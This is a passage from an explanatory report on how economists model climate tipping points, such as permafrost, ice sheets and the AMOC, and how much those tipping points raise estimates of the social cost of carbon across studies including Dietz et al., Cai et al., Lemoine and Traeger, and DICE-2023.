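In the productivity design, most of the carbon price reflects the value of reducing the chance of the event. Once the event has happened, the price falls from $71 to $11 because cutting emissions can no longer prevent the loss, even though people are much worse off. Cai notes that the price drops immediately even if the damage takes a long time to reach its full size.

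The carbon price doesn't drop when tipping raises climate sensitivity, because each tonne emitted afterwards does more harm. In Lemoine and Traeger's version of this design, the planner responds to tipping by cutting emissions much more sharply. So crossing a threshold justifies a lower carbon price only if the main harm is already unavoidable and later emissions don't make it worse.

A loss that people can repair has less effect on policy. *How to prepare for and adapt to a climate tipping point* (Muttoni, 2023) includes a design in which a catastrophe destroys capital such as buildings and machines once and changes nothing else. If such an event would destroy a fifth of all capital, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw calculate a carbon price of $18.50, only about $3 more than without a tipping point.

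#### Modelling the process itself

Some tipping points can be modelled without a hazard rate. Permafrost, one of the eight that Dietz and colleagues include, releases carbon as it thaws region by region, so a modeller can write an equation for the release at each temperature instead of assigning a probability to a single event.

Suppose each degree of warming eventually releases 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from permafrost, a round number for illustration. One tonne from a power station then causes enough warming to release another 0.045 tonnes. That release causes a little more warming and a much smaller further release, bringing the total to about 1.047 tonnes. If the social cost of carbon is $100 per tonne without permafrost, including these emissions adds at most $4.70, and less if the thaw is slow, because later damage is discounted.

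This design has no single event after which the carbon price suddenly changes. It requires more physics, including the speed of the thaw and the share of the carbon that escapes as methane. In return, the modeller can use measurable quantities instead of a probability based on expert judgement. The design suits permafrost better than the AMOC, where the main uncertainty is whether the system will tip at all.

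### A threshold that the planner learns about

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, there is a fixed temperature threshold, but the planner doesn't know where it is. It is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit T̄. If the planet warms from Tₜ to Tₜ₊₁ without exceeding that limit, the chance of crossing the threshold is

h = (Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ)/(T̄ − Tₜ).

In the main version, the upper limit for the tipping threshold is 4.27°C, which put the expected threshold at 2.5°C in 2005. The range of possible thresholds narrows as the planet warms without tipping, so the risk of tipping from another 0.1°C of warming is 3.1 per cent at 1°C and 7.9 per cent at 3°C. If the temperature stays constant or falls, the risk is zero.

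The planner faces one possible tipping point at a time and knows what effect it would have. In one set of runs, crossing the threshold raises climate sensitivity from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C. In another, crossing it makes the land and oceans remove carbon dioxide from the air 25, 50 or 75 per cent more slowly.

Without a tipping point, the optimal carbon tax in 2015 is about $10 a tonne and warming peaks at 3.3°C. The strongest change in climate sensitivity raises the tax to $13.50 and lowers the peak to 2.8°C, while the weakest lowers the peak to 3.0°C. The strongest change in carbon removal raises the tax to $14 and lowers the peak to 3.0°C, while the weakest lowers the peak only to 3.2°C. All these figures are for paths on which the system happens not to tip.

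The planner accepts some risk of tipping. Given the range of thresholds in 2005, the chance of tipping is about 73 per cent if warming peaks at 3.3°C and still about 58 per cent if it peaks at 2.8°C. On the model's assumptions about damage and discounting, lowering the peak further would cost more than it was worth.

As in the simple calculation, a narrower range has a larger effect. With an upper limit of 3°C, the 2015 tax rises as high as $16.50 and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As the limit rises towards 9°C, the results approach those without a tipping point.

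The type of tipping point also affects the timing of policy. A jump in climate sensitivity does more harm if the air already contains a lot of carbon dioxide, because the planner cannot remove it quickly. This tipping point therefore adds relatively little to the carbon tax at first and more later in the century. Weaker natural carbon sinks are harmful even if the weakening happens early, so their effect on the tax is steadier over time.

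Learning could also give the planner a reason to stop warming at the highest temperature known to be safe, since only further warming carries a risk. When Lemoine and Traeger removed the delay between emissions and warming, the best policy held the temperature constant for most of the next century. It did not do so with the delay restored, because the temperature peaks only after carbon dioxide concentrations have begun to fall, and keeping it at the peak would usually require higher emissions.

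#### Other ways to interpret a quiet past

The assumption that past temperatures are safe strongly affects the optimal carbon tax. Li and colleagues describe a different model, by Gerlagh and Liski, in which the planner doesn't know whether tipping is possible at all. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that the system cannot tip, and a 50 per cent chance that it has a 2 per cent risk of tipping each year. After fifty years without tipping, the chance that the danger is real falls to 27 per cent. This reassures the planner, and the optimal tax can grow more slowly than the economy. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the planner infers from the same history that the threshold must be close, and the tax grows faster than the economy.

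The threshold may also vary at random, so a temperature that was safe last year might not be safe next year. The planner then learns nothing from the past, and the risk continues for as long as the planet stays warm. Cooling the planet after the temperature has peaked therefore still reduces the risk, whereas in Wiskich's version with a fixed threshold, the tipping damage from a tonne of emissions falls to zero after the peak.

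Real systems can also respond late. Li and colleagues describe a proposal by Crépin and Nævdal to model the stress on a system separately from the temperature. Stress builds up with warming and fades over time, and the system tips when stress passes an unknown level. Stress can keep rising for years after the temperature stops rising, so a temperature that seems safe may eventually tip the system. The fixed-threshold design fits systems that respond quickly and visibly, but it describes an ice sheet poorly.

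### When one event makes another more likely

A slow loss can matter beyond its own damage if it makes a faster one more likely. For example, meltwater from Greenland makes the North Atlantic less salty and could weaken the AMOC.

At a discount rate of 3.7 per cent, a loss of 10 per cent of output has a present value of about $30 trillion if it builds up over 1,000 years and about $340 trillion if it builds up over 50. Suppose the slower loss comes from the collapse of Greenland's ice and the faster one from a shutdown of the AMOC. If Greenland's collapse raises the chance of an AMOC shutdown by 20 percentage points, and the shutdown follows soon afterwards, the added risk is worth $68 trillion in expected losses. This raises the cost of tipping Greenland from $30 trillion to $98 trillion.

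Cai and colleagues include links of this kind, based on a survey of experts. The hazard rate of each tipping point depends on which others have already tipped, and some links lower the risk instead of raising it. In their model, passing a tipping point usually lowers the social cost of carbon, but the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet greatly increases it, because the planner then has a stronger reason to protect the AMOC. If the AMOC shuts down anyway, the social cost of carbon falls sharply.

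*Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) connects three tipping points through temperature. The first raises climate sensitivity from 3 to 5°C, the second halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the air, and the third makes damage rise with the cube of warming instead of the square. Separately, they add $1.50, $1.10 and $2.40, respectively, to an optimal 2015 carbon tax of $5.70. The third has the largest effect because it raises damage directly, while the other two do so only indirectly and after a delay.

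With all three tipping points possible, the tax is about $11, and peak warming falls from close to 4°C to just below 3°C. The joint increase in the tax exceeds the sum of the separate increases by about 5 per cent in 2015 and about 30 per cent in 2050. Extra warming from one event makes the others more likely, but this is partly offset because an emission cut that helps prevent one also helps prevent the rest. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), also finds that the tipping points raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 per cent.

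The starting tax of $5.70 is low partly because Lemoine and Traeger removed an allowance for catastrophes that Nordhaus had built into DICE's damage function. Keeping it would have counted some of the same losses twice. When three explicit tipping points replace the allowance, the tax is close to the $10 in their earlier model, which used standard DICE without a tipping point. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a general allowance can give a similar carbon tax today. However, a government could not use such an allowance to work out how to change the tax if one of the systems tips.

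## How much tipping points raise the estimated cost of carbon

Economists who model tipping points explicitly usually find a higher social cost of carbon, but they disagree widely about how much higher. One prominent study finds an increase of a quarter, while another reaches a figure almost eight times that of the model it started from. Much of this difference comes from discounting and the size of the starting figure, and little of it from how the studies treat ice or ocean currents.

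### Eight tipping points in one model

Dietz and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that model the economic effects of at least one tipping point. Many represented tipping as an arbitrary loss of economic output, which is hard to check against climate science. The 21 papers with some physical basis used different economic models, emissions paths and discount rates, so nobody could add up their results. Dietz and colleagues therefore rebuilt the tipping points from this literature as modules of a single integrated assessment model.

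The model follows a fixed, mid-range emissions path, converts global warming into warming in each country, and applies separate damage estimates for temperature and sea-level rise. The researchers ran it 10,000 times, drawing new values for the uncertain quantities each time, including whether and when certain systems tip. Without tipping points, the average social cost of carbon for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $52.03. With all eight included, it was $64.80, or 24.5 per cent higher. The $60 measure from the earlier examples would pass only at the higher figure.

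| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon | How it acts in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean methane hydrates | +13.1% | Methane from the seabed adds to warming |
| Permafrost | +8.4% | Thawing soils release carbon dioxide and methane |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% | Higher seas |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% | Higher seas |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% | Droughts and floods in India |
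| Amazon rainforest | +0.1% | Dying trees release carbon |
| AMOC slowdown | −1.4% | Less warming in some countries |
| Snow and sea-ice feedback | −1.7% | Less warming in the long run |
| All eight | +24.5% | |

More than half of the total comes from methane hydrates, an ice-like mixture of water and methane in ocean sediments. This is also one of the least certain estimates. The two studies that model hydrates include scenarios with very different methane releases, which raise the social cost of carbon by anywhere from 4.1 to 49.2 per cent. The other seven tipping points together add about 11 per cent. Four of these, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon, dominate public discussion but add only about 3 per cent.

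Some of the small entries reflect narrow assumptions. The Amazon module releases 50 billion tonnes of carbon over fifty years, about five years' worth of emissions from fossil fuels and industry, and counts no other cost of losing the forest. The two ice-sheet modules predict less sea-level rise than the more detailed models that the IPCC assessed in 2013. The snow and ice entry is negative because standard climate models already include extra warming from the loss of reflective snow and ice, and hold this effect constant, while in the module it weakens as less snow and ice remains to melt.

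Dietz and colleagues say their total is probably an underestimate. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) repeat this in *Reply to Keen et al*, responding to critics who thought the figures were far too low.

#### When the increase is larger

A small number of runs with very bad outcomes pull up the 24.5 per cent increase in the average social cost of carbon. The median increase was 18.8 per cent, and more than three-quarters of the runs had an increase below 24.5 per cent. One run in 200 had an increase above 132 per cent.

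These bad runs count for more if society is more averse to risk. In this model, η from the discounting formula also sets the degree of risk aversion. In the main version η is 1.5, so a dollar lost by someone with a quarter of the usual consumption counts eight times as much as one lost by someone with the usual amount. If η is 2, it counts sixteen times as much. Raising η to 2 increases the effect of tipping points from 24.5 to 58.2 per cent, although the median increase is still only 22 per cent.

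The effect also grows if warming slows economic growth as well as lowering output. The main version gives the two possibilities equal weight. If all the damage falls on growth, tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by 87 per cent, the largest percentage increase. But in this version the social cost of carbon is already thousands of dollars a tonne without tipping points, so the $200 measure passes easily and including them makes almost no difference to the decision.

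When Dietz and colleagues vary all these assumptions together, the social cost of carbon rises by 42.8 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent range from −0.3 to 186 per cent. It at least doubles in about 10 per cent of the runs. *Costly tipping points*, an article on co-author Gernot Wagner's website, argues that this possibility matters more than the headline increase of 25 per cent.

The runs behind the 10 per cent chance of doubling differ partly because of uncertainty about the world, such as how much methane escapes. They also differ in ethical choices, such as the discount rate, and in the mixture of growth and output damage, with every mixture treated as equally likely. A government that had settled its discount rate would face a different chance of doubling, which might be higher or lower.

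In the runs, tipping points also make future consumption harder to predict. They increase the spread of average world consumption, relative to its mean, by 79 per cent in 2050 and 34 per cent in 2100.

### Five tipping points and a change of preferences

Cai and colleagues obtained a much larger result in 2016 when they added five tipping points to the 2013 version of DICE: the AMOC, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon, and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific. They based the hazard rates on an earlier survey of experts.

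The paper's estimate of the social cost of carbon for 2010 rises from $15 to $116 a tonne when it makes two changes to the DICE model at once, only one of which concerns the climate.

| | Without tipping points | With five tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| DICE's original preferences | $15 | $28 |
| Changed preferences about risk and time | $36 | $116 |

Under the original preferences, tipping points add $13 to the $15 estimate, nearly doubling it. Changing the preferences first raises the estimate to $36, and tipping points then multiply it by 3.2. Because the two changes reinforce each other, there is no single correct way to divide the $101 total increase between them. Tipping points account for $13 of it if they are added first and $80 if they are added second.

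#### Mostly about time

In DICE, one parameter sets both how much the planner dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Cai and colleagues separate the two by using Epstein-Zin preferences. They raise risk aversion from 1.45 to 3.066 and the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how willing the planner is to shift consumption between years, from about 0.7 to 1.5.

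The second change works much like lowering the discount rate. In the discounting formula, η is one divided by this elasticity. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the new setting lowers Nordhaus's discount rate from 4.4 to about 2.8 per cent. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth about $13 today at the first rate and $61 at the second.

In another run, which separates the effects of risk and time, Cai and colleagues raised the elasticity to 1.5 but set risk aversion at only 0.67, less than half its value in DICE. With tipping points included, the social cost of carbon still rose from $28 to $104. Increasing risk aversion to 3.066 added only $12, bringing the figure to $116. That figure therefore depends far more on the planner's attitude to the future than on their attitude to risk, though very high risk aversion, at 10, would raise it to $146.

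Cai and colleagues defend their settings with evidence from financial markets, including the returns investors demand for holding shares. Separating risk from time is sound in principle, and Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) also describe them as distinct concepts in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, although DICE still uses one number for the consumption of different generations. It is less clear that shareholders' behaviour should determine how a government weighs the interests of people not yet born. Anyone who rejects the higher elasticity for that reason should put more weight on the $28 estimate than on the $116 one.

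#### Large losses with small probabilities

Cai and colleagues assume that each of the five tipping points eventually removes 5 to 15 per cent of world output, and that all five together remove 38 per cent. They call these assumptions the most debatable part of their model, because there are so few estimates to draw on. The expected loss is far smaller, at 0.53 per cent of output in 2100 and 1.89 per cent in 2200, because most of the events are unlikely and the damage takes decades or centuries to build up.

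A modest expected loss can support a high carbon price, because the price depends on how much an extra tonne changes the loss. The policy that is best in the model without tipping points or changed preferences leaves a 46 per cent chance that at least one system tips by 2100, and the strict policy lowers this to 11 per cent. Since the losses are permanent, the benefit of avoiding them continues long after 2100, and the lower discount rate gives those later years more weight.

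When Cai and colleagues varied the assumed size of the losses from tipping points and the time those losses take to develop, the social cost of carbon ranged from $50 to $166. Even the lowest figure is above the $36 estimated without tipping points.

### Links between tipping points add little to today's price

Domino effects are unlikely to explain why five tipping points could add more than eight do, because three separate models find that these effects change the current carbon price little. In Cai and colleagues' model, links between systems raise the price from $109 to $116, and more pessimistic assumptions raise it only to $121. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the joint effect on the 2015 carbon tax is only about 5 per cent above the sum of the separate effects.

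In the model by Dietz and colleagues, tipping points add 24.5 per cent to the estimated cost of carbon, whether their effects are modelled jointly or modelled separately and summed. The two figures match partly by coincidence, because some links between tipping points raise the cost and others lower it. Without the two beneficial tipping points, the remaining six add 28.9 per cent jointly and 27.6 per cent separately. The model leaves out 12 of the 56 possible links, so the true effect might be larger.

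Economists can therefore get a close estimate of how much tipping points add to today's cost of carbon by studying them one at a time and adding the results. This method works less well later in the century, when more warming makes chains of tipping events more likely.

### Percentages and dollars

Dietz and colleagues find that tipping points add $12.77 to a starting figure of $52, an increase of about a quarter. Cai and colleagues, under DICE's original preferences, add $13 to a starting figure of $15, nearly doubling it. The dollar increases are similar partly by luck, since the two studies cover different systems and use dollars from different years, but they show how much the percentage depends on the estimate of ordinary climate damage used as the starting figure.

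This affects how analysts should apply one study's results to another estimate. Suppose a government's social cost of carbon is $100 without tipping points. Multiplying it by 1.9, the ratio from Cai and colleagues, would add about $90 for tipping damage, but the increase in their model was only $13.

Whether to add a dollar amount or a percentage for tipping points depends on why the government's figure is higher. If it uses a lower discount rate, the estimated damage from tipping points should rise too, often by more than ordinary damage because more of it comes late, so a percentage may be too low. If the government has instead counted more deaths from heat, the cost of losing an ice sheet has no reason to rise in proportion, and adding a dollar amount makes more sense.

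The same caution applies to Lemoine and Traeger's model, in which tipping points nearly double the carbon tax but add only about $5 to it in 2015 and $14 in 2050. This increase still lowers peak warming by about 1°C, so small dollar amounts can have a large effect on the best policy if abatement is cheap.

### Losses that markets do not price

The main estimates discussed so far mostly concern market output or an equivalent share of it. Cai, Judd and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies*, instead examined losses of services that people value but don't buy, such as the enjoyment of a living forest. They combined market consumption c and environmental services s, per person, in the formula

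[(1 − γ) · c^(1−1/σ) + γ · s^(1−1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ sets the weight on environmental services, and σ measures how easily market goods can replace them. If σ is low, more consumption cannot make up for a lost forest, and the remaining services become more valuable as people grow richer.

In the main version, γ is 0.02 and σ is 0.5. The tipping point permanently removes 5 per cent of environmental services. Its annual probability is zero up to 1°C of warming and rises to 5 per cent at 4°C, so the chance of tipping by 2100 is about 60 per cent. The optimal carbon tax is about $12 per tonne of carbon dioxide without the tipping point and $20 with it, converted from the paper's figures per tonne of carbon. If the event also removes 5 per cent of market goods, the tax rises to $42.

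Almost all of the first increase depends on σ. When σ is 1, the tipping point raises the tax by less than 3 per cent. The formula shows why. The value of all environmental services, as a share of consumption, is

γ/(1 − γ) · (c/s)^(1/σ − 1).

Consumption starts at about ten times the level of environmental services. If σ is 1, those services are worth about 2 per cent of consumption however rich people become, so losing 5 per cent of them costs about 0.1 per cent of consumption. If σ is 0.5, they are worth about 20 per cent of consumption at the start and about 40 per cent once consumption has doubled, so the same loss costs about 1 per cent of consumption at first and about 2 per cent after the doubling.

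Lowering σ therefore makes the environment harder to replace and also about ten times as valuable from the start. The paper notes that there is little evidence about σ and presents its results as an illustration. They are good evidence that a small loss outside the market could matter, but they provide little support for any particular carbon tax.

### From a detailed model to a simple allowance

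The loss of the Greenland ice sheet, which is slow and has a market cost, is at the other extreme. Nordhaus's *Global Melting?* adds a small model of the ice sheet to DICE. Without climate policy, the ice sheet probably disappears over roughly the next thousand years, but including it raises the social cost of carbon by less than 5 per cent under all the discount rates and melting assumptions in the study. A tipping point can therefore be permanent and still add little to the social cost of carbon today.

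DICE-2023, the newer version by Barrage and Nordhaus, covers more tipping points with much less detail. Its damage function is

loss = 0.003467 · T²,

where T is warming in degrees Celsius. The loss of 3.12 per cent at 3°C includes the 1-point allowance for tipping points taken from Dietz and colleagues. Nothing in the model can tip. Barrage and Nordhaus were able to avoid modelling tipping points explicitly, but only because another team had already done so.

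Without the allowance, the loss at 3°C would be 2.12 per cent. If the social cost of carbon rises roughly in proportion to the loss, the allowance should raise it by about 47 per cent. This is nearly twice the increase that Dietz and colleagues found in their main version, even though the allowance comes from their paper.

The smaller ordinary damage in DICE explains some of the difference, but the shape of the curve may explain more. In the original results, tipping points reduce consumption by about 1 per cent at 3°C of warming and 1.4 per cent at 6°C. A quadratic allowance that matches the detailed model at 3°C departs from it at higher and lower temperatures. It gives a loss of 4 per cent at 6°C and only 0.25 per cent at 1.5°C, when some systems may already have tipped.

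Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage function suits warming of 1 to 4°C and does not reflect thresholds at 1.5 or 2°C beyond those in the earlier study. They also test a different damage function with a 9 per cent loss at 3°C. That change alone would almost triple damages, which is a much larger effect than the tipping allowance has.

### Tipping points beside other changes to the models

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, compared tipping points with other modelling improvements, using the many papers that report results with and without a particular feature. Including tipping points raises the social cost of carbon by around 50 per cent, after allowing for differences in discounting, emissions and other features. Better climate equations, lasting damage to the economy, and limits on replacing nature with market goods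 each have an effect of similar size. Giving more weight to poor people's losses has the largest effect, more than doubling the estimate on average.

Analysts cannot multiply all these increases together. In Moore and colleagues' statistical model of the literature, the mean estimate rises from $186 with none of nine such features to $367 with all nine. The increase would have been far greater if several features had each independently added 50 per cent. But few published models combine many of the features, so the statistical model rests on little evidence about how they interact.

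They also found that discounting accounts for 25 per cent of the explained variation between published estimates, while climate tipping points account for roughly none. This seems to contradict the 50 per cent increase, but the main reason is probably that only about 2 per cent of the literature represents tipping points in the climate system. A feature that raises an estimate by 50 per cent produces only about a thirteenth as much variation when it appears in 2 per cent of estimates as when it appears in half of them.

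Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who had produced the estimates. Most of the experts surveyed thought the published figures were too low. On average, the 48 who gave complete answers thought that the social cost of carbon in the literature was $60 and that the best estimate was $142. They attributed about $15 of the $82 gap, less than a fifth, to tipping points, $16 to the damage function and $13 to the limits on replacing nature.

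Ordinary damages that models leave out can matter as much as tipping points. UC San Diego's *Study finds ocean impacts nearly double economic cost of climate change* describes a calculation that adds damage to the oceans, including poorer nutrition from failing fisheries and the value people place on marine life. This raises the social cost of carbon from $51 to $97.20. Dietz and colleagues started from almost the same figure, but the increase they found for eight tipping points was less than a third as large.

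### Whether the tax itself should follow tipping indicators

A government could include tipping damage when it sets a carbon tax and still use a simple rule afterwards. Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*, tested whether a more elaborate rule is worth the trouble. Their model has twelve generations alive at any time, and its damage function contains the term

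(T/(2 · TP))^6.754,

where T is warming and TP is a tipping variable that drifts at random. Suppose warming is 3°C. If TP is 3, this term lowers output by about 1 per cent. If TP drifts down to 2, the same warming lowers output by more than 12 per cent.

The simplest tax depends only on the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. It raises overall welfare by as much as a 1.6 per cent increase in consumption would, but the first generations lose up to 5 per cent. When Kübler and colleagues chose the tax and the way of sharing its revenue so that no generation was worse off, the gain fell to 0.42 per cent. Letting the tax also respond to the carbon intensity of the economy and to how close the climate is to tipping increased the gain to only 0.45 per cent.

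This supports simple carbon taxes, but not leaving tipping points out of the calculation. The damage function includes the tipping variable under both rules, so the simple tax already reflects the average risk. The extra 0.03 percentage points measure the value of adjusting the tax as the risk changes. That figure may overstate what real governments could gain, because in the model the government observes the tipping variable directly, while nobody can measure how close the AMOC is to its threshold as accurately.

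### What the estimates imply for strictness

All the models below support some emission cuts even without tipping points, so they differ mainly on how large the cuts should be. The dollar figures are per tonne of carbon dioxide and come from different years, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Study and version | Without tipping points | With tipping points | Implication for strictness |
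|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues, main version | $52 | $65 | Measures costing up to $13 more become worthwhile |
| Dietz and colleagues, all damage to growth | Thousands of dollars | 87% higher | Little change, since nearly every measure already passes |
| Cai and colleagues, five tipping points, original preferences | $15 | $28 | Stricter, but the $60 measure still fails |
| Cai and colleagues, five tipping points, changed preferences | $36 | $116 | Emissions end by 2050 instead of 2100; warming stays near 1.4°C instead of 2.3°C |
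| Cai and colleagues, non-market loss only | $12 | $20 | Slightly less warming |
| Cai and colleagues, market and non-market loss | $12 | $42 | Much less warming |
| Lemoine and Traeger, three tipping points | $5.70 | $11 | Warming peaks just below 3°C instead of near 4°C |
| Nordhaus, Greenland only | DICE's usual figure | Less than 5% higher | Almost no change |
| Barrage and Nordhaus, general allowance | DICE-2023 without the allowance | About 47% higher, by proportion | Stricter, with no special effort to stop at a threshold |
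| Moore and colleagues, average across papers | Varies | About 50% higher | At a starting figure of $100, the $115 measure passes and the $200 measure fails |
| Kübler and colleagues, tax tied to tipping indicators | Not reported | Not reported | A simple tax gives about 93% of the gain from the more complex one |

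## What models with tipping points still leave out

A model can include a tipping point but leave out most of the harm it would do. In the model by Dietz and colleagues, where tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about a quarter, a dying Amazon releases carbon but no species disappear, and a weaker AMOC changes temperatures but not rainfall. Most of the missing effects look costly, and critics have concluded that the estimate is far too low, but the largest item already in the total is probably too high.

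### The dispute over 1.4 per cent

The tipping-point losses given earlier, about 1 per cent of world consumption at 3°C of warming and 1.4 per cent at 6°C, come from a curve that Dietz and colleagues fitted to their results. In a 2022 letter, *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues called the 1.4 per cent figure inconceivable. The Earth was last 6°C warmer about 40 million years ago, and they did not believe that the world could pass every tipping point on the way there and lose so little.

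In their reply, Dietz and colleagues explained that 1.4 per cent is only the extra loss from tipping points, calculated as the difference between running the model with and without them. It excludes the ordinary damage from 6°C of warming, which is much larger. They agreed that the true figure was probably higher, because economists had not yet modelled some tipping points, some of the links between them and some of the harm they cause.

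The reply corrects a misreading, but the curve is still a poor guide to a world 6°C warmer. Going from 3°C to 6°C of warming adds only 0.4 percentage points to the loss from tipping points, partly because the snow and ice feedback weakens. Beyond about 7°C, the eight tipping points together slightly cool the modelled planet, and beyond about 10°C they become a benefit on the fitted curve. The data behind the curve also stop in 2200, long before an ice sheet could finish melting. These problems matter less for the headline increase of a quarter, because the main version follows a mid-range emissions path on which 6°C should be rare.

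Much of the letter concerns a different formula, which Dietz and colleagues borrowed from an older model called MERGE to represent harm outside markets, such as damage to ecosystems and health:

loss = 0.0032 · T².

It gives a loss of 2 per cent at 2.5°C and does not reach 100 per cent until 17.7°C. Keen and colleagues object that one arbitrary point fixes the whole curve. The 2 per cent came from government spending on the environment in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by about 0.5°C, so they attach it to 0.5°C instead. The coefficient then rises to 0.08, and the loss reaches 100 per cent at about 3.5°C. They also suggest an S-shaped curve, because a quadratic rises too smoothly to imitate tipping:

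loss in per cent = 100/(1 + e^(2.4 · (2 − T))).

They are right that the original calibration is arbitrary, but their replacements give implausibly large losses at low warming. At 1.5°C, roughly today's warming, the new quadratic gives a loss of 18 per cent and the S-shaped curve gives 23 per cent. People would have to regard the non-market harm from present warming as equivalent to losing about a fifth of their consumption. Dietz and colleagues also point out that the recalibration treats all American spending on environmental controls in the 1990s as climate policy, though much of it paid for cleaner air and water.

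The original formula hardly affects the main result. Dietz and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis, and adding it changes the increase from 24.5 to 26.9 per cent. The letter gives good reasons to distrust the curve at high temperatures, but no usable larger estimate. Its objection about the AMOC is more damaging, because the disagreement there is over whether the effect is a cost at all.

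### The AMOC as a test case

Dietz and colleagues took their AMOC module from Anthoff, Estrada and Tol (2016). Experiments with three climate models had shown that an AMOC slowdown would cool the world by less than greenhouse gases are expected to warm it, so a slowdown would delay warming. Anthoff, Estrada and Tol found that its effects on welfare would be modest and mostly positive. Keen and colleagues replied that this defies good sense, and cited research that predicts a catastrophic fall in food production.

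The benefit of an AMOC slowdown follows from how the economists valued temperature. In one of their two methods, Anthoff and colleagues fitted a damage function to 27 published estimates. In this function, welfare is highest at one temperature and falls in a straight line on either side. Suppose a country loses 2 per cent of its income for each degree above or below its best temperature, and warming has taken it 3°C above. A slowdown that cools it by 1°C then cuts its loss from 6 to 4 per cent of income. On this reasoning, a larger slowdown can look better than a small one. In the model by Dietz and colleagues, every AMOC scenario lowers the social cost of carbon, and the largest reduction, 5.7 per cent, occurs when the circulation loses two-thirds of its strength.

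Even with this damage function, a very large cooling would do harm. If a collapse cooled the same country by 8°C, the country would end up 5°C below its best temperature, and its loss would rise from 6 to 10 per cent. Cooling on that scale is possible. According to *A simulated AMOC collapse in an unreviewed preprint cut wheat, corn and rice harvests* (Villellas, 2026), cities such as London and Reykjavik cool by 3 to 5°C after a collapse in one climate model, while the same regions cool by 7 to 13°C in other recent simulations.

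#### Carbon the ocean no longer absorbs

The AMOC carries carbon-rich surface water into the deep ocean, so a weaker circulation leaves more carbon dioxide in the air. *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake and increases the social cost of carbon* (Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo, 2025) added this effect to Dietz and colleagues' model.

The researchers first had to separate the effect of a weaker circulation from that of warming, which also changes how much carbon the ocean absorbs. In a detailed climate model, they let carbon dioxide rise but switched off its influence on temperature. They then added different amounts of fresh water to the North Atlantic to weaken the circulation. Carbon uptake fell roughly in proportion to the weakening. When the flow dropped from its pre-industrial 19 million cubic metres a second to 10 million, the ocean absorbed about 0.2 billion tonnes less carbon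 each year.

Climate models project that the AMOC will weaken by 20 to 50 per cent by 2100 on a mid-range emissions path. The ocean would then hold 3.9 to 12.4 billion tonnes less carbon, roughly as much as fossil fuels emit in five to fifteen months. This would increase global warming by less than 1 per cent, but the extra damage up to 2200 has a present value of $3.1 trillion to $8.4 trillion and raises the social cost of carbon by 0.5 to 1.63 per cent.

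Adding this to the 1.4 per cent reduction that Dietz and colleagues found gives a total between −0.9 and +0.2 per cent. The sum is rough because the two studies discount the future differently, but it shows that one missing effect could turn the benefit into a cost. *Response of atmospheric pCO2 to a strong AMOC weakening*, which used another climate model, also found that a weaker AMOC leaves more carbon dioxide in the air, but the effect was small because many changes on land and in the ocean cancelled out.

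#### Temperature patterns and a full collapse

Work from 2026 casts doubt on the cooling benefit. Integrated assessment models estimate each country's warming from climate simulations in which the AMOC already weakens, so adding a separate AMOC module counts some of the cooling twice. Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns on the global social cost*, allowed for the weakening already in the data and re-estimated how each country's temperature would respond. The temperature changes still lowered the social cost of carbon overall, but only because the planet as a whole became cooler; their pattern across countries raised it. Earlier work had attributed the benefit to the cooling of northern countries. Schaumann (2026), in *Quantifying AMOC Uncertainty in European Climate Damage Projections*, sets out a way to measure how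 much of the uncertainty in Europe's projected damage comes from the AMOC, since such projections usually include the AMOC only implicitly.

The global cooling that follows a full AMOC collapse might not last. PIK's *AMOC collapse could turn Southern Ocean into carbon source* (2026) describes simulations in which the circulation shuts down in an otherwise stable climate. Stronger mixing then brings carbon-rich deep water to the surface around Antarctica, and the carbon it releases over hundreds of years warms the planet by 0.17 to 0.27°C. The AMOC did not recover in simulations with carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million or more, and today's concentration is about 430.

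This extra warming has a cost even at a fairly high discount rate. In the damage function used earlier, warming of 3.2°C instead of 3°C costs another 0.6 per cent of output. That loss would have a present value of about $31 trillion if it came at once. If it built up over 300 years, its present value at a discount rate of 3.7 per cent would be about $6 trillion. An analyst would still have to multiply either figure by the probability of a collapse.

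That probability is also in dispute. Carbon Brief reports that the IPCC considers a collapse before 2100 unlikely. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) estimates that at the projected speed of warming, a collapse could begin at about 2.5°C, perhaps around 2060. An earlier estimate of the threshold was 4°C. The IPCC's view and the 2060 estimate could both be right, since a collapse that began in 2060 might not finish until after 2100. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo expect a collapse to raise the cost considerably, but their figures cover only a gradual weakening.

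### Harm that still has no price

| Effect of a weaker or collapsed AMOC | Likely effect on the social cost of carbon | What economists have estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Lower average world temperature | Lowers it | Included in the reductions of 0.7 to 5.7% |
| Uneven cooling and warming across countries | Raises it | Direction only |
| Less carbon absorbed by the ocean | Raises it | +0.5 to +1.63%, for a weakening |
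| Carbon released from the Southern Ocean | Raises it | Extra warming only, for a collapse |
| Smaller harvests | Probably raises it | Harvests and prices, but no social cost of carbon |
| Changed rainfall, sea level and storms | Probably raises it | None |

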